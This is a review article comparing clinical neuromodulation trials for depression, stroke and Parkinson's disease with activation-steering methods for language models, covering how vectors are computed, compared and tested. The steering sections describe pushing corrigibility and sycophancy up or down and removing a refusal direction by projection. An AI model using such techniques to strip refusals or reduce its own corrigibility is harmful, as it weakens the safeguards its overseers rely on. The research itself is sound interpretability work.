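Clinicians usually find the treatment site from standard landmarks on the head. Morriss, Briley and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose the site from each patient's own brain connections instead. Their BRIGhTMIND trial, published in 2024 as *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, randomly assigned 255 patients to 20 sessions of one treatment or the other. For the theta burst group, they used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, to find the part of the left prefrontal cortex most strongly influenced by the right anterior insula, because earlier research had linked a disturbance in that connection to depression. For the other group, they used an ordinary structural scan to locate the standard site.

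Both groups improved, and the improvement lasted for 26 weeks. Their scores on the Hamilton scale differed by an average of 0.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of two points in either direction.

The group with the personalised target also received a faster, patterned form of stimulation called theta burst. *Effectiveness of theta burst versus high-frequency repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in patients with depression* (Blumberger, Vila-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) compared theta burst with the standard high-frequency pattern in 414 patients and found them about equally effective, so it is unlikely that a better target made up for a worse pattern. BRIGhTMIND had no sham group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement either treatment caused.

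Another treatment that uses brain scans to choose the site has done much better. In *Stanford Neuromodulation Therapy (SNT)*, Cole, Phillips and colleagues (2022) targeted the prefrontal spot whose activity tends to fall when activity in the subcallosal region rises. They gave ten sessions a day for five days. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by an average of 53% with real stimulation and 11% with sham. But the trial included only 29 patients, and the team changed both the target and the dose, so the scans may have contributed little to the success.

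### Direct current in the clinic and at home

*Transcranial direct current stimulation as an additional treatment* (Burkhardt, Kumpf and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial called DepressionDC at eight German hospitals. The 160 patients were already taking an antidepressant and had 24 half-hour sessions of real or sham stimulation over six weeks. Depression scores on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale fell by 8.2 points with real stimulation and 8.0 with sham.

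A year later, *Home-based transcranial direct current stimulation treatment for major depressive disorder* (Woodham, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2024) reported a positive trial of 174 people in Britain and the United States, who used a device at home for 36 sessions over ten weeks with remote supervision. On the Hamilton scale, 58% responded to real current and 38% to sham. Three earlier trials of home treatment had found no benefit, but two were very small and none lasted more than six weeks.

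The better result may be due to the longer course or to the patients, a third of whom were having no other treatment. Imperfect blinding may also have contributed. At the end, 78% of the active group guessed that they had received real current, compared with 59% of the sham group. Some may have guessed from skin redness, which 64% of the active group and 19% of the sham group reported. Others may have guessed "active" because they felt better.

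A true benefit of about two points on the 60-point Montgomery-Åsberg scale would fit both the German and home trials, so they conflict less than their headline results suggest. The home trial found a benefit of 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 6.1. The German trial's interval runs from 2.4 points in favour of sham to 2.9 in favour of real current. A pooled analysis of nine earlier trials, which Woodham and colleagues cite, also favoured real current, with response rates of 31% against 19% for sham.

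### Vagus nerve stimulation for depression

The FDA approved vagus nerve stimulation for depression in 2005, although the only sham-controlled trial had failed. The review *Vagus nerve stimulation (VNS)* reports that, among 235 patients, 15% responded after ten weeks of stimulation and 10% after ten weeks of sham. The more favourable evidence came from an unblinded comparison, in which 27% of patients with the implant responded, compared with 13% of those who had only their usual treatment. In 2007 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance programme Medicare, refused to pay for the treatment because it found the evidence insufficient, according to *A Possible Role for the Vagus Nerve in Physical and Mental Health*. Since 2019 CMS has offered coverage for patients in an approved placebo-controlled trial lasting at least a year, under *Vagus Nerve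 Stimulation (VNS) for Treatment Resistant Depression (TRD)*.

The next trial, RECOVER, addressed the main objections to the first, that ten weeks was too short and the current too low. *Vagus nerve stimulation in treatment-resistant depression* (Conway, Aaronson and colleagues) describes 493 patients who all had implants, with the device switched on for 12 months in about half of them. The main outcome was the share of time from month 3 to month 12 in which a patient's Montgomery-Åsberg score was at least 50% below its starting level. The groups did not differ significantly. Medthority's *Brain Stimulation publishes key RECOVER study data* (2024), a reprint of the manufacturer's announcement, gives a p-value of 0.137, above the trial's threshold of 0.023.

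The announcement attributes this to a strong response in the sham group. Charles Conway, who led the trial, suggested in WashU's *Vagus nerve stimulation relieves severe depression* that this may have happened because every patient knew doctors would switch on all the devices at the end of the year, which may have improved the mood of those still waiting.

Several secondary outcomes did favour stimulation. Conway and colleagues found that patients on stimulation spent more time in response, as rated by hospital clinicians (p = 0.004) and by the patients themselves (p = 0.049). With four rating scales and two thresholds for improvement, there were at least eight chances to find a difference. A simple correction for eight comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.006, and of these two results only the clinicians' ratings meet that threshold. This correction is somewhat strict, because the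 scales overlap. But hoarseness is a common side effect of stimulation, so patients and clinicians may sometimes have guessed whose device was on.

Choosing an outcome after the trial makes the results still harder to interpret. In a retrospective analysis, *Characterizing the effects of vagus nerve stimulation* reports significant differences on three of four scales if one counts smaller improvements and looks only at months 10 to 12. That would be a reasonable main outcome for a new trial, but the result is weak evidence here because the researchers chose this outcome after seeing the original one fail.

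*Durability of the benefit of vagus nerve stimulation* (Conway, Rush and colleagues, 2026) followed 214 patients from the active group for a second year, when everyone knew the device was on and doctors could freely change other treatments. About 80% of those who had benefited after one year were still benefiting after two. This is encouraging because severe depression often returns, but the study had no control group, and the figure only measures how long improvement lasted among people who had already improved. The headline of Dyer's (2026) ScienceAlert report on the research, *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Has a Profound Impact on Severe Depression*, is much stronger than the sham-controlled result.

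### Cortical stimulation after stroke

The difficulty of measuring depression doesn't seem enough to explain the failures, because a trial of stimulation after stroke also failed, and its researchers measured arm movement, which is more concrete. In earlier experiments, rats and monkeys with damage to the motor cortex had recovered more movement if they received stimulation near the injury while they practised using the affected limb.

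*Epidural Electrical Stimulation for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Levy, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) reports EVEREST, a trial of the same approach in people. The researchers assigned 104 patients to stimulation and 60 to a control group. Surgeons placed electrodes over the motor cortex of 94 patients in the stimulation group, and both groups had six weeks of rehabilitation. Success required a set improvement on two tests of arm function four weeks after rehabilitation ended, which 32% of the stimulation group and 29% of the control group achieved. Stimulation showed no clear benefit, even though the control patients had no operation and any placebo effect from surgery should have favoured the stimulation group.

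Stimulation made the limb move during testing in only 13 patients, nine of whom met the goal. In the animal experiments, researchers had used such movements to set the strength of the current. For most of the patients, doctors had no such guide and no direct sign that the current was reaching the intended pathway. The difference between these 13 patients and the rest may be real, but it comes from a later analysis of a very small group. Patients whose limbs moved may also have had less damage to the motor pathways, and so a better chance of recovering anyway.

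### How much people improve on sham

The share of sham patients who responded ranged from 10% in the first vagus nerve trial and 17% in the subcallosal trial to 38% in the home trial of direct current. These figures include natural recovery and regression to the mean as well as any placebo effect. Because they vary so much between trials, a researcher cannot judge a new open-label result by subtracting a standard sham response.

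In Parkinson's disease, sham treatment can affect movement as well as mood. Reyhanli, Ortega-Márquez and colleagues (2026), in *Reconsidering Placebo Effects in Neuromodulation for Parkinson's Disease*, pooled 17 trials of magnetic and direct current stimulation with 654 participants. Motor scores improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation immediately after sham treatment, compared with about one standard deviation after real treatment. They also cite earlier research in which the placebo response to sham surgery was more than four times as large as the response to sham medication. Trials of implants therefore need a sham control even when doctors can measure the symptom directly.

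Expectation can also change how people rate themselves without changing what they can do. *Attention neuroenhancement through tDCS or neurofeedback* (Rêgo, Gonçalves and Boggio, 2022) gave 80 healthy students nine sessions of direct current stimulation, neurofeedback or a sham version of one of these. The groups did not differ on an attention test or in their brain responses to it, but students in both the real and sham groups reported that their attention had improved.

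Whether a treatment appears to work can depend on what it is compared with. *Electromagnetic neuromodulation for chronic pain* (Dipietro, Ramos-Estebanez and colleagues, 2026) summarises trials of electrodes implanted over the spinal cord. The odds of halving the pain were roughly 10 to 60 times higher with the implant than with ordinary medical care. But a Cochrane review of low back pain concluded that the implants probably do not reduce pain after six months compared with placebo stimulation. The two analyses covered different patients, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

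### What the successful treatments share

| Treatment | Effect visible within minutes | Main outcome | Earlier surgery destroying the target | Result against a control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | Yes | Movement | Yes | Large benefit |
| Thalamic stimulation for epilepsy | No | Seizure count | In a few patients | Moderate benefit |
| Magnetic stimulation for depression | No | Rated mood | No | Modest benefit, mixed trials |
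| Direct current for depression | No | Rated mood | No | Small benefit or none |
| Vagus nerve stimulation for depression | No | Rated mood | No | Missed its main outcome |
| Deep brain stimulation for depression | In some patients | Rated mood | Yes | Two negative trials, one positive |
| Cortical stimulation after stroke | In 13 patients | Arm function | No | Missed its main outcome |

Some treatments that failed had the same kinds of support as those that succeeded. Surgeons had treated depression by destroying tissue in the subcallosal area, but stimulating that area failed in controlled trials. Animal experiments supported stimulation for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, which succeeded, but also cortical stimulation for stroke, which failed. Cortical stimulation failed even though it was tested against an objective outcome, which makes a trial easier to interpret.

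An agreed mechanism is an even poorer guide to which treatments hold up. Doctors still disagree about how stimulation helps in Parkinson's disease, and researchers can usually offer a plausible mechanism for a treatment that fails. Thibaut, Zafonte and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Negative Results in tDCS Research*, discuss a pain trial in which adding direct current to cognitive behavioural therapy gave no extra benefit. They find this unsurprising because the current acted on movement circuits and the therapy on prefrontal ones. This explanation may be right, but it came after the result. Dipietro and colleagues describe a similar pattern across pain treatments, in which an early theory leads to new devices and clinical use, and mixed results then lead researchers to revise the theory.

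Quick feedback is the standout advantage in Parkinson's disease. A surgeon can see a tremor stop, move the electrode if it doesn't, and raise the current until the patient moves well or side effects appear. This lets doctors correct for differences between patients without understanding those differences. But immediate effects are useful only if they predict lasting benefit. Patients with depression sometimes feel sudden calm during surgery, but this has not reliably predicted who will be well six months later.

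The epilepsy trial shows that stimulation can work without quick feedback, and magnetic stimulation seems to help depression without it too. Doctors treating Parkinson's disease had both quick feedback and the right target, along with symptoms that they could measure in minutes and reproduce in monkeys. With so few treatments to compare, nobody can say how much of their success came from the feedback and how much from the target.

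## How a steering vector is computed and applied

Steering gives researchers the same quick feedback that helps surgeons treat a tremor. They can change a model's activations, read the reply seconds later and try another setting if the result isn't useful. The basic calculation requires only two sets of prompts, an average and an addition.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) described a method that many later researchers have used or adapted. They tested it on two sizes of Meta's chatbot Llama 2 Chat. They started from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour of interest and the other showing its opposite. For example, one question about corrigibility, or willingness to be corrected, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more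 slang, where answer A is yes and B is no.

The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once with the letter A at the end and once with B, and recorded the activation at that letter. The activation at the last token is useful because attention has already brought in information from everything before it. The two texts differ only in that token, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they share, including the topic and wording of the question. The difference still partly reflects the letters themselves, so it helps if the answer that shows the behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B.

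A single pair gives a noisy result, so the researchers averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here n is the number of pairs, aᵢ⁺ is the activation for pair i with the answer that shows the behaviour, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation with the opposite answer. All the activations come from the same layer. Computing a vector this way took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

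To steer the model, a researcher adds the vector to the activation h at that layer while the model writes its reply:

h′ = h + αv̂, where v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The length of the vector, ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing v by this length gives v̂, which has the same direction as v and a length of 1, so the steering strength α alone sets the size of the push. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

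*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) multiplies the raw average difference by α, without normalising it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) normalises the vector and sets the strength in proportion to the length of each token's activation. A strength of 2 can therefore mean very different amounts of steering in different papers.

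### A worked example

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of thousands, and a researcher had two pairs of prompts. The first pair gives a difference of (2, 0, 0) and the second gives (2, 2, 0).

- The average difference is v = (2, 1, 0).
- Its length is √(2² + 1² + 0²) = √5 ≈ 2.24.
- Dividing by the length gives v̂ ≈ (0.89, 0.45, 0).
- Multiplying by a strength of 4 gives (3.58, 1.79, 0).
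- Adding this to an activation of (1, 1, 1) gives (4.58, 2.79, 1).

The first number rises most because both pairs differed there, and the third stays the same because neither did. Only one pair differed in the second number, and we can't tell from the average whether the behaviour or an accident of wording caused that difference. Averaging over more pairs would make such accidents matter less. If only one pair in 100 had that difference of 2, the average would be (2, 0.02, 0).

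A strength of 4 is large here, because the original activation has a length of only √3, or about 1.73.

Averaging doesn't remove an incidental feature that most of the examples share. Xenos and colleagues showed this with ten concepts from AxBench, a common set of steering tasks scored from 0 to 2. They computed a vector for each concept by subtracting the average activation across all the concepts from the average for that one. With a normal mix of topics, the steered model scored 0.565. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the score fell to 0.306, and the vector pointed largely towards the topic. Subtracting the topic's direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing the confounding topic. The team's own method keeps the directions in which the target concept's activations vary more than those of other concepts. It scored 0.543 without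 any information about topics.

### Where the method came from

Before 2023, researchers who steered language models usually had to search for each vector separately, by trial and adjustment. In 2022, for example, Subramani and colleagues used such searches to find vectors that made a model reproduce particular sentences almost exactly.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) aimed to make a model more truthful. It used probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, to find the attention heads (separate units within an attention step) that best distinguished true statements from false ones. It then shifted the activations of only those heads. The researchers had to choose how many heads to shift and how strongly.

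Two months later, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that one pair of prompts could be enough. Using a method they called activation addition, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model processed another prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

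Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced later in 2023, also starts from differences between contrasting prompts but does not average them. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), it uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. Contrastive activation addition, the method that uses hundreds of pairs, followed in December 2023 and appeared at a major conference in 2024. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, also from December 2023, introduced a method that does not need opposite prompts. The method subtracts the average activation on a sample of general training text from the average on text with the desired property. This is useful for properties such as literary style, which have no obvious opposite.

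### What researchers settle by trial and error

None of these formulas specifies which layer to use, so researchers find it by testing. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the strongest effect around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at 14 or 15 in the larger one. When Turner and colleagues steered an older model, GPT-2-XL, towards weddings, the effect peaked at layer 6 of 48, where more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The Toronto team searched in a similar way when they tested one electrode contact after another, but a researcher steering a model can test every layer on hundreds of prompts.

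Trying many settings and keeping the best makes a method look somewhat better than it is, because the best score is often partly due to luck. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers on the same 50 test questions they used to measure the effect. Luck probably explains little of their result, though, because steering had its largest effect at similar layers for all seven behaviours they tested.

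Researchers also have to decide which tokens to steer. Activation addition applies the vector to tokens at the start of the prompt, and contrastive activation addition applies it to every token after the prompt. The mean-centring experiments applied it only to the final token. Researchers must also balance the strength of steering against the quality of the text. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of multipliers because they found that large ones made the text worse.

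Even with careful choices, the effect varies with the behaviour. In the larger Llama model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the corrigibility vector added, and 0.45 with it subtracted. But adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) reduced the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

The choice of contrasting texts also matters, and realistic examples are not always best. A 2026 blog post described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics, partly by stopping it from looping. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the current activations. Astra had found the direction by comparing short artificial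 texts with and without repetition. This worked substantially better than using Qwen's own answers, perhaps because such pairs differ in fewer irrelevant ways.

### Training the vector

Researchers can also train a steering vector by gradient descent instead of computing it from recorded activations. They freeze the model, add a trial vector to its activations, and measure how likely the desired answer is. They then adjust the vector slightly to make that answer more likely, and repeat. This method requires examples of desired answers but not of opposite ones.

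The amount of data used to train a steering vector varies widely. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used 48,000 examples to train a vector of 2,048 numbers that made a language model imitate a small random neural network. The researchers chose the layer by trying them all. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed when they added 0.5 to every whole number in the input. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors trained on one example can change behaviours such as refusal across many inputs.

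A trained steering vector is optimized only for its effect on the output, so a vector that works need not correspond to a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four unrelated tasks when applied at four different strengths.

### Raising or clamping a feature

A sparse autoencoder provides a ready-made set of directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard formula, in which the autoencoder approximates an activation as a weighted sum of its features plus a constant:

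h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + b

Each f is the direction of one feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. To raise feature j, a researcher adds a multiple of fⱼ, as with any other steering vector. To clamp it at a value c, the researcher adds (c − aⱼ)fⱼ. If the feature is at 1 and the target is 4, this adds three times fⱼ. If the feature is already at 4, the activation stays the same. Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

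The autoencoder needs a large amount of ordinary text for training, but no labelled pairs. Afterwards, a researcher still has to find a useful feature among thousands or millions. A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, which is a poor guide to how the model behaves when someone amplifies it. Anthropic researchers point out on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, that two features can be active on the same prompt when only one affects the answer. A language model was modestly better at predicting which features would work for steering when it was given the later features that each one connects to.

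### Removing a direction

Sometimes the aim is to stop a behaviour, such as refusing requests. Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector can do too little when the behaviour is strongly present and too much when it is absent. Projection avoids this by first measuring how much of the direction the activation contains and then removing exactly that amount:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

The dot in h · v̂ means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. In the three-dimensional example, h · v̂ is 3/√5, or about 1.34, and subtracting that multiple of v̂ from h changes (1, 1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.4, 1). The new activation has no component along (2, 1, 0), since 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.4 = 0.

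Removing a direction requires the same contrasting prompts as adding one, but there is no strength to tune. The researcher still has to choose the layers and tokens, and zero may not be a neutral value. If the model's activations on ordinary text have a component along the direction, removing it completely pushes the model into an unusual state.

### Steering with neurons

The methods so far need prompts or a trained autoencoder to find a direction, but the model's weights already contain hundreds of thousands of possible steering vectors. Each neuron in an MLP step has a fixed output vector, which it multiplies by its current activity and adds to the residual stream. A researcher can add the same vector at a chosen strength.

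Qwen3-8B has 442,368 such neurons, and the *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each one up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". Each push started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream and was weakened if the reply was incoherent. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. Under strong pushes, changing only how the prompts were grouped for processing changed about a third of the replies, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in a repeat of the test.

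Computing a neuron's output vector requires no data, but someone must choose the neuron. One way to choose is to use a recent tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), to see what a neuron's output makes the model likely to say. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, ran this tool in reverse to make steering vectors from a few words describing a behaviour. On a small Qwen model, the vectors worked well for writing in capital letters but were unreliable for behaviours that a few words cannot capture.

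Steering can target a small group of neurons together. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of 1 to 64 neurons in the attention heads, fewer than 0.1% of those available. For each of 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating English into French, they typically compared 100 prompts that included ten solved examples with 100 that included none. They measured the difference in each neuron's average activity between the two sets and estimated which differences would most improve the answer. They then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to steer and how strongly to steer each one.

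The adjustment is necessary because neurons interact. Among the 16 neurons that looked most helpful for translation, some made the correct answer less likely when the researchers steered them alone, and the best strength for one neuron depended on how they steered another. Small groups of neurons worked clearly better when spread over several layers than when kept in one. The final interventions worked better than an older method that adds one vector to the whole residual stream, and often matched the effect of giving the model ten solved examples.

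### How the methods compare

Trained methods did better in the broadest recent comparison. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model. Most methods used 72 contrasting pairs of responses for each of 500 concepts. Another AI model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. The table shows some results for the smaller Gemma on English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score.

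| Method | How researchers find the direction | Rise in concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in every layer, with strength varying by token | Training | 1.31 |
| Trained changes within a small set of directions | Training | 1.21 |
| Single trained vector | Training | 0.71 |
| Difference of means | Averaging | 0.31 |

Yang and colleagues left sparse autoencoder features and principal components out of their table because the overall improvement from each was below 0.1. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96, and they found no steering method that had a stronger effect without also causing more side effects.

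The gap between training and averaging may be smaller in practice. The researchers made all methods that steer at one place use layer 20 because several trained methods already used it. Difference of means might have done better elsewhere. Averaging also kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, while several trained methods needed many more to approach their best results.

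Better averaging can help considerably. Xenos and colleagues compared their own method with six others on three models and four sets of tasks, and it came first in all 12 combinations. On AxBench it scored 75 to 151% higher than an ordinary difference of means. But none of the other six methods used gradient descent, so the result does not show that averaging can match the best trained methods.

Sparse autoencoders have been the most disappointing method for steering, although they produced its most famous demonstration. *AxBench* (2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform them, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* finds no clear advantage for them in comparable settings. A feature that describes what a model is reading well may not be effective for changing what it writes.

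In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neuron output vectors steer several openly available models about as well as trained methods. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. This avoids training a new vector for every behaviour, but much of the work becomes finding the right neuron.

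The result is surprising because researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offers an explanation. Steering depends more on what a neuron adds to the residual stream than on what activates it. A neuron may respond to many kinds of text, but in the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, it added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

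## Testing whether a steering effect is real and specific

Comparisons between steering methods mostly rely on scores averaged over many prompts. The average can be good even if a vector has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts. A good average also doesn't show that the vector's direction matters, because adding a random vector of the same size might change the answers too.

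### What an average can hide

Panickssery and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on seven behaviours when they introduced it. Seven months later, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried the method on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a chatbot's personality and opinions. They used the smaller Llama 2 model and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. For each question, they measured the gap between the logits of the answer showing the behaviour and the other answer. Logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities, and raising the gap by 1 multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues measured the gap at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and used the slope of the best-fitting line to summarise how well steering worked.

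Some behaviours responded well. On other datasets the questions split into two groups, and on several the vector moved nearly half of them in the wrong direction. The model answered the same questions with and without the vector, so these reversals are real effects of steering. Such a vector can still have a good average effect. If the gap rises by 3 on 60 questions and falls by 1 on 40, the average change is +1.4.

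The answer format caused part of the problem. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters A and B in the training examples, but the effect still depended on which letter marked the target answer. Steering worked better on one corrigibility dataset when the corrigible answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset when the matching answer was A.

They also tested the vectors with new instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

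*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering helped on average but moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). The paper also compared vectors built from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, solved examples and a final answer. No kind was clearly best, so better prompts are unlikely to fix steering for a behaviour that steers badly.

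### Other models

A steering method that works in one model may fail in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. None of the three uses a difference of means, so the results don't apply directly to contrastive activation addition.

Two of the methods are meant to compress solved examples into a vector, so that the model can do a task without them. For a task vector, the researcher records an activation from a prompt with solved examples and uses it to replace the activation on a new prompt. For a function vector, the researcher sums the average outputs of selected attention heads and adds the result to the residual stream. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They counted how often each method recovered at least 90% of the accuracy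 the model reached with five solved examples in its prompt.

Task vectors did so in 35% of combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so in 20% with the original settings and in 52% after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads. The 52% is inflated because it uses the best score among a very large number of settings, each tested on only 50 word pairs. The failures had no obvious connection to the models' design, though task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the larger models tested.

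The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words whose probability rose between the two. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. On a test of common misconceptions, it increased the share of probability that the 7-billion-parameter Llama assigned to true answers from 0.41 to 0.52. It made little difference in most of the other models, and in the largest Qwen 2 model it reduced the share from 0.63 to 0.46.

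### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is the relevant comparison for steering, because anyone who wants a chatbot to talk about baseball can ask it to. Similarly, in the trial of thalamic stimulation for tremor, doctors compared the new treatment with the operation it might replace.

*AxBench* made this comparison for 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. Another AI model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a response with a 0 on any rating gets 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half, so a strength that suited only the first half by chance would not raise the score.

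Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1. The difference of means averaged 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165. In the larger model, prompting scored above 1.07 at both layers tested, while no steering method scored above 0.63. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so its poor steering score doesn't mean its direction was unrelated to the concept.

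Later studies have narrowed the gap between sparse autoencoders and other steering methods. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes the autoencoders' poor results partly to the choice of features. Choosing features by their effect on the output, instead of by the text that activates them, nearly tripled the autoencoders' score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to topics using the tags that people put on their online forum posts. These features scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher on their topics than it had in AxBench, so some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts.

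In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate this pattern by varying the strength from token to token, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Prompting therefore no longer has a clear lead over the best steering methods on this benchmark. However, the method learns from responses to prompts, so a researcher first needs a prompt that works at least some of the time.

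### Predicting which vectors will fail

Testing a vector on hundreds of questions takes little time, but it doesn't explain why steering works well for one behaviour and badly for another. Braun and colleagues found two signs of poor steering in the activations used to compute the vector, both related to how consistently the examples differ.

One is how well the differences between pairs agree in direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

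cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Braun and colleagues computed it between each pair's difference and the final steering vector, which is the average of those differences. The differences mostly pointed in a similar direction on the most steerable datasets, but many were almost at right angles to the steering vector on the least steerable ones.

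The other is how far the two groups of activations overlap along the steering vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s⁺² + s⁻²))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. A higher d′ was associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

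Collecting more examples would probably not have helped much. For most datasets, including those whose vectors steered badly, a vector computed from 150 pairs pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed from 500 (cosine similarity above 0.95).

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

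SNR = ‖v‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

The vector v is the average difference, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the variances within the two groups, summed over all the numbers in an activation. Across datasets and layers, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variation. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 within single models, and it was still 0.74 after the researchers allowed for differences between datasets or layers.

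Part of this correlation may come from how steerability was measured. A longer vector gives a stronger push at the same multiplier and also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. But directional agreement, which ignores length, correlated with steerability almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the ratio detects by making artificial activations in which they knew a feature's true direction. The ratio tended to be higher when the computed vector pointed closer to the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), and it depended much less on how many other features were active. A vector may therefore often fail because the right direction can't be found from the examples. Nobody has yet shown this in a real model, where the true direction is unknown, and the tests covered only multiple-choice questions and one way of computing vectors.

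These predictors are still more useful than the scans that guided the first depression implants. Those scans showed the same overactivity in patients who responded to the implants and patients who did not.

### The parts of a controlled test

Even if a vector works on new questions, its effect may come from general disruption of the model. A controlled test has to compare the vector with others, and the parts of such a test roughly match those of a clinical trial.

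| Clinical trial | Steering test | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sham stimulation | Random directions | Sham stimulation is inactive, but a random vector changes activations |
| New patients | Held-out prompts | A researcher can run the same prompt with and without steering |
| Blinded rater | Person or AI judge unaware of which vector produced the text | An AI judge may repeat the same mistake thousands of times |

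Steering with a random vector is more like stimulating an arbitrary part of the brain than like leaving the device off. It shows how much of the effect any disturbance of similar size would produce.

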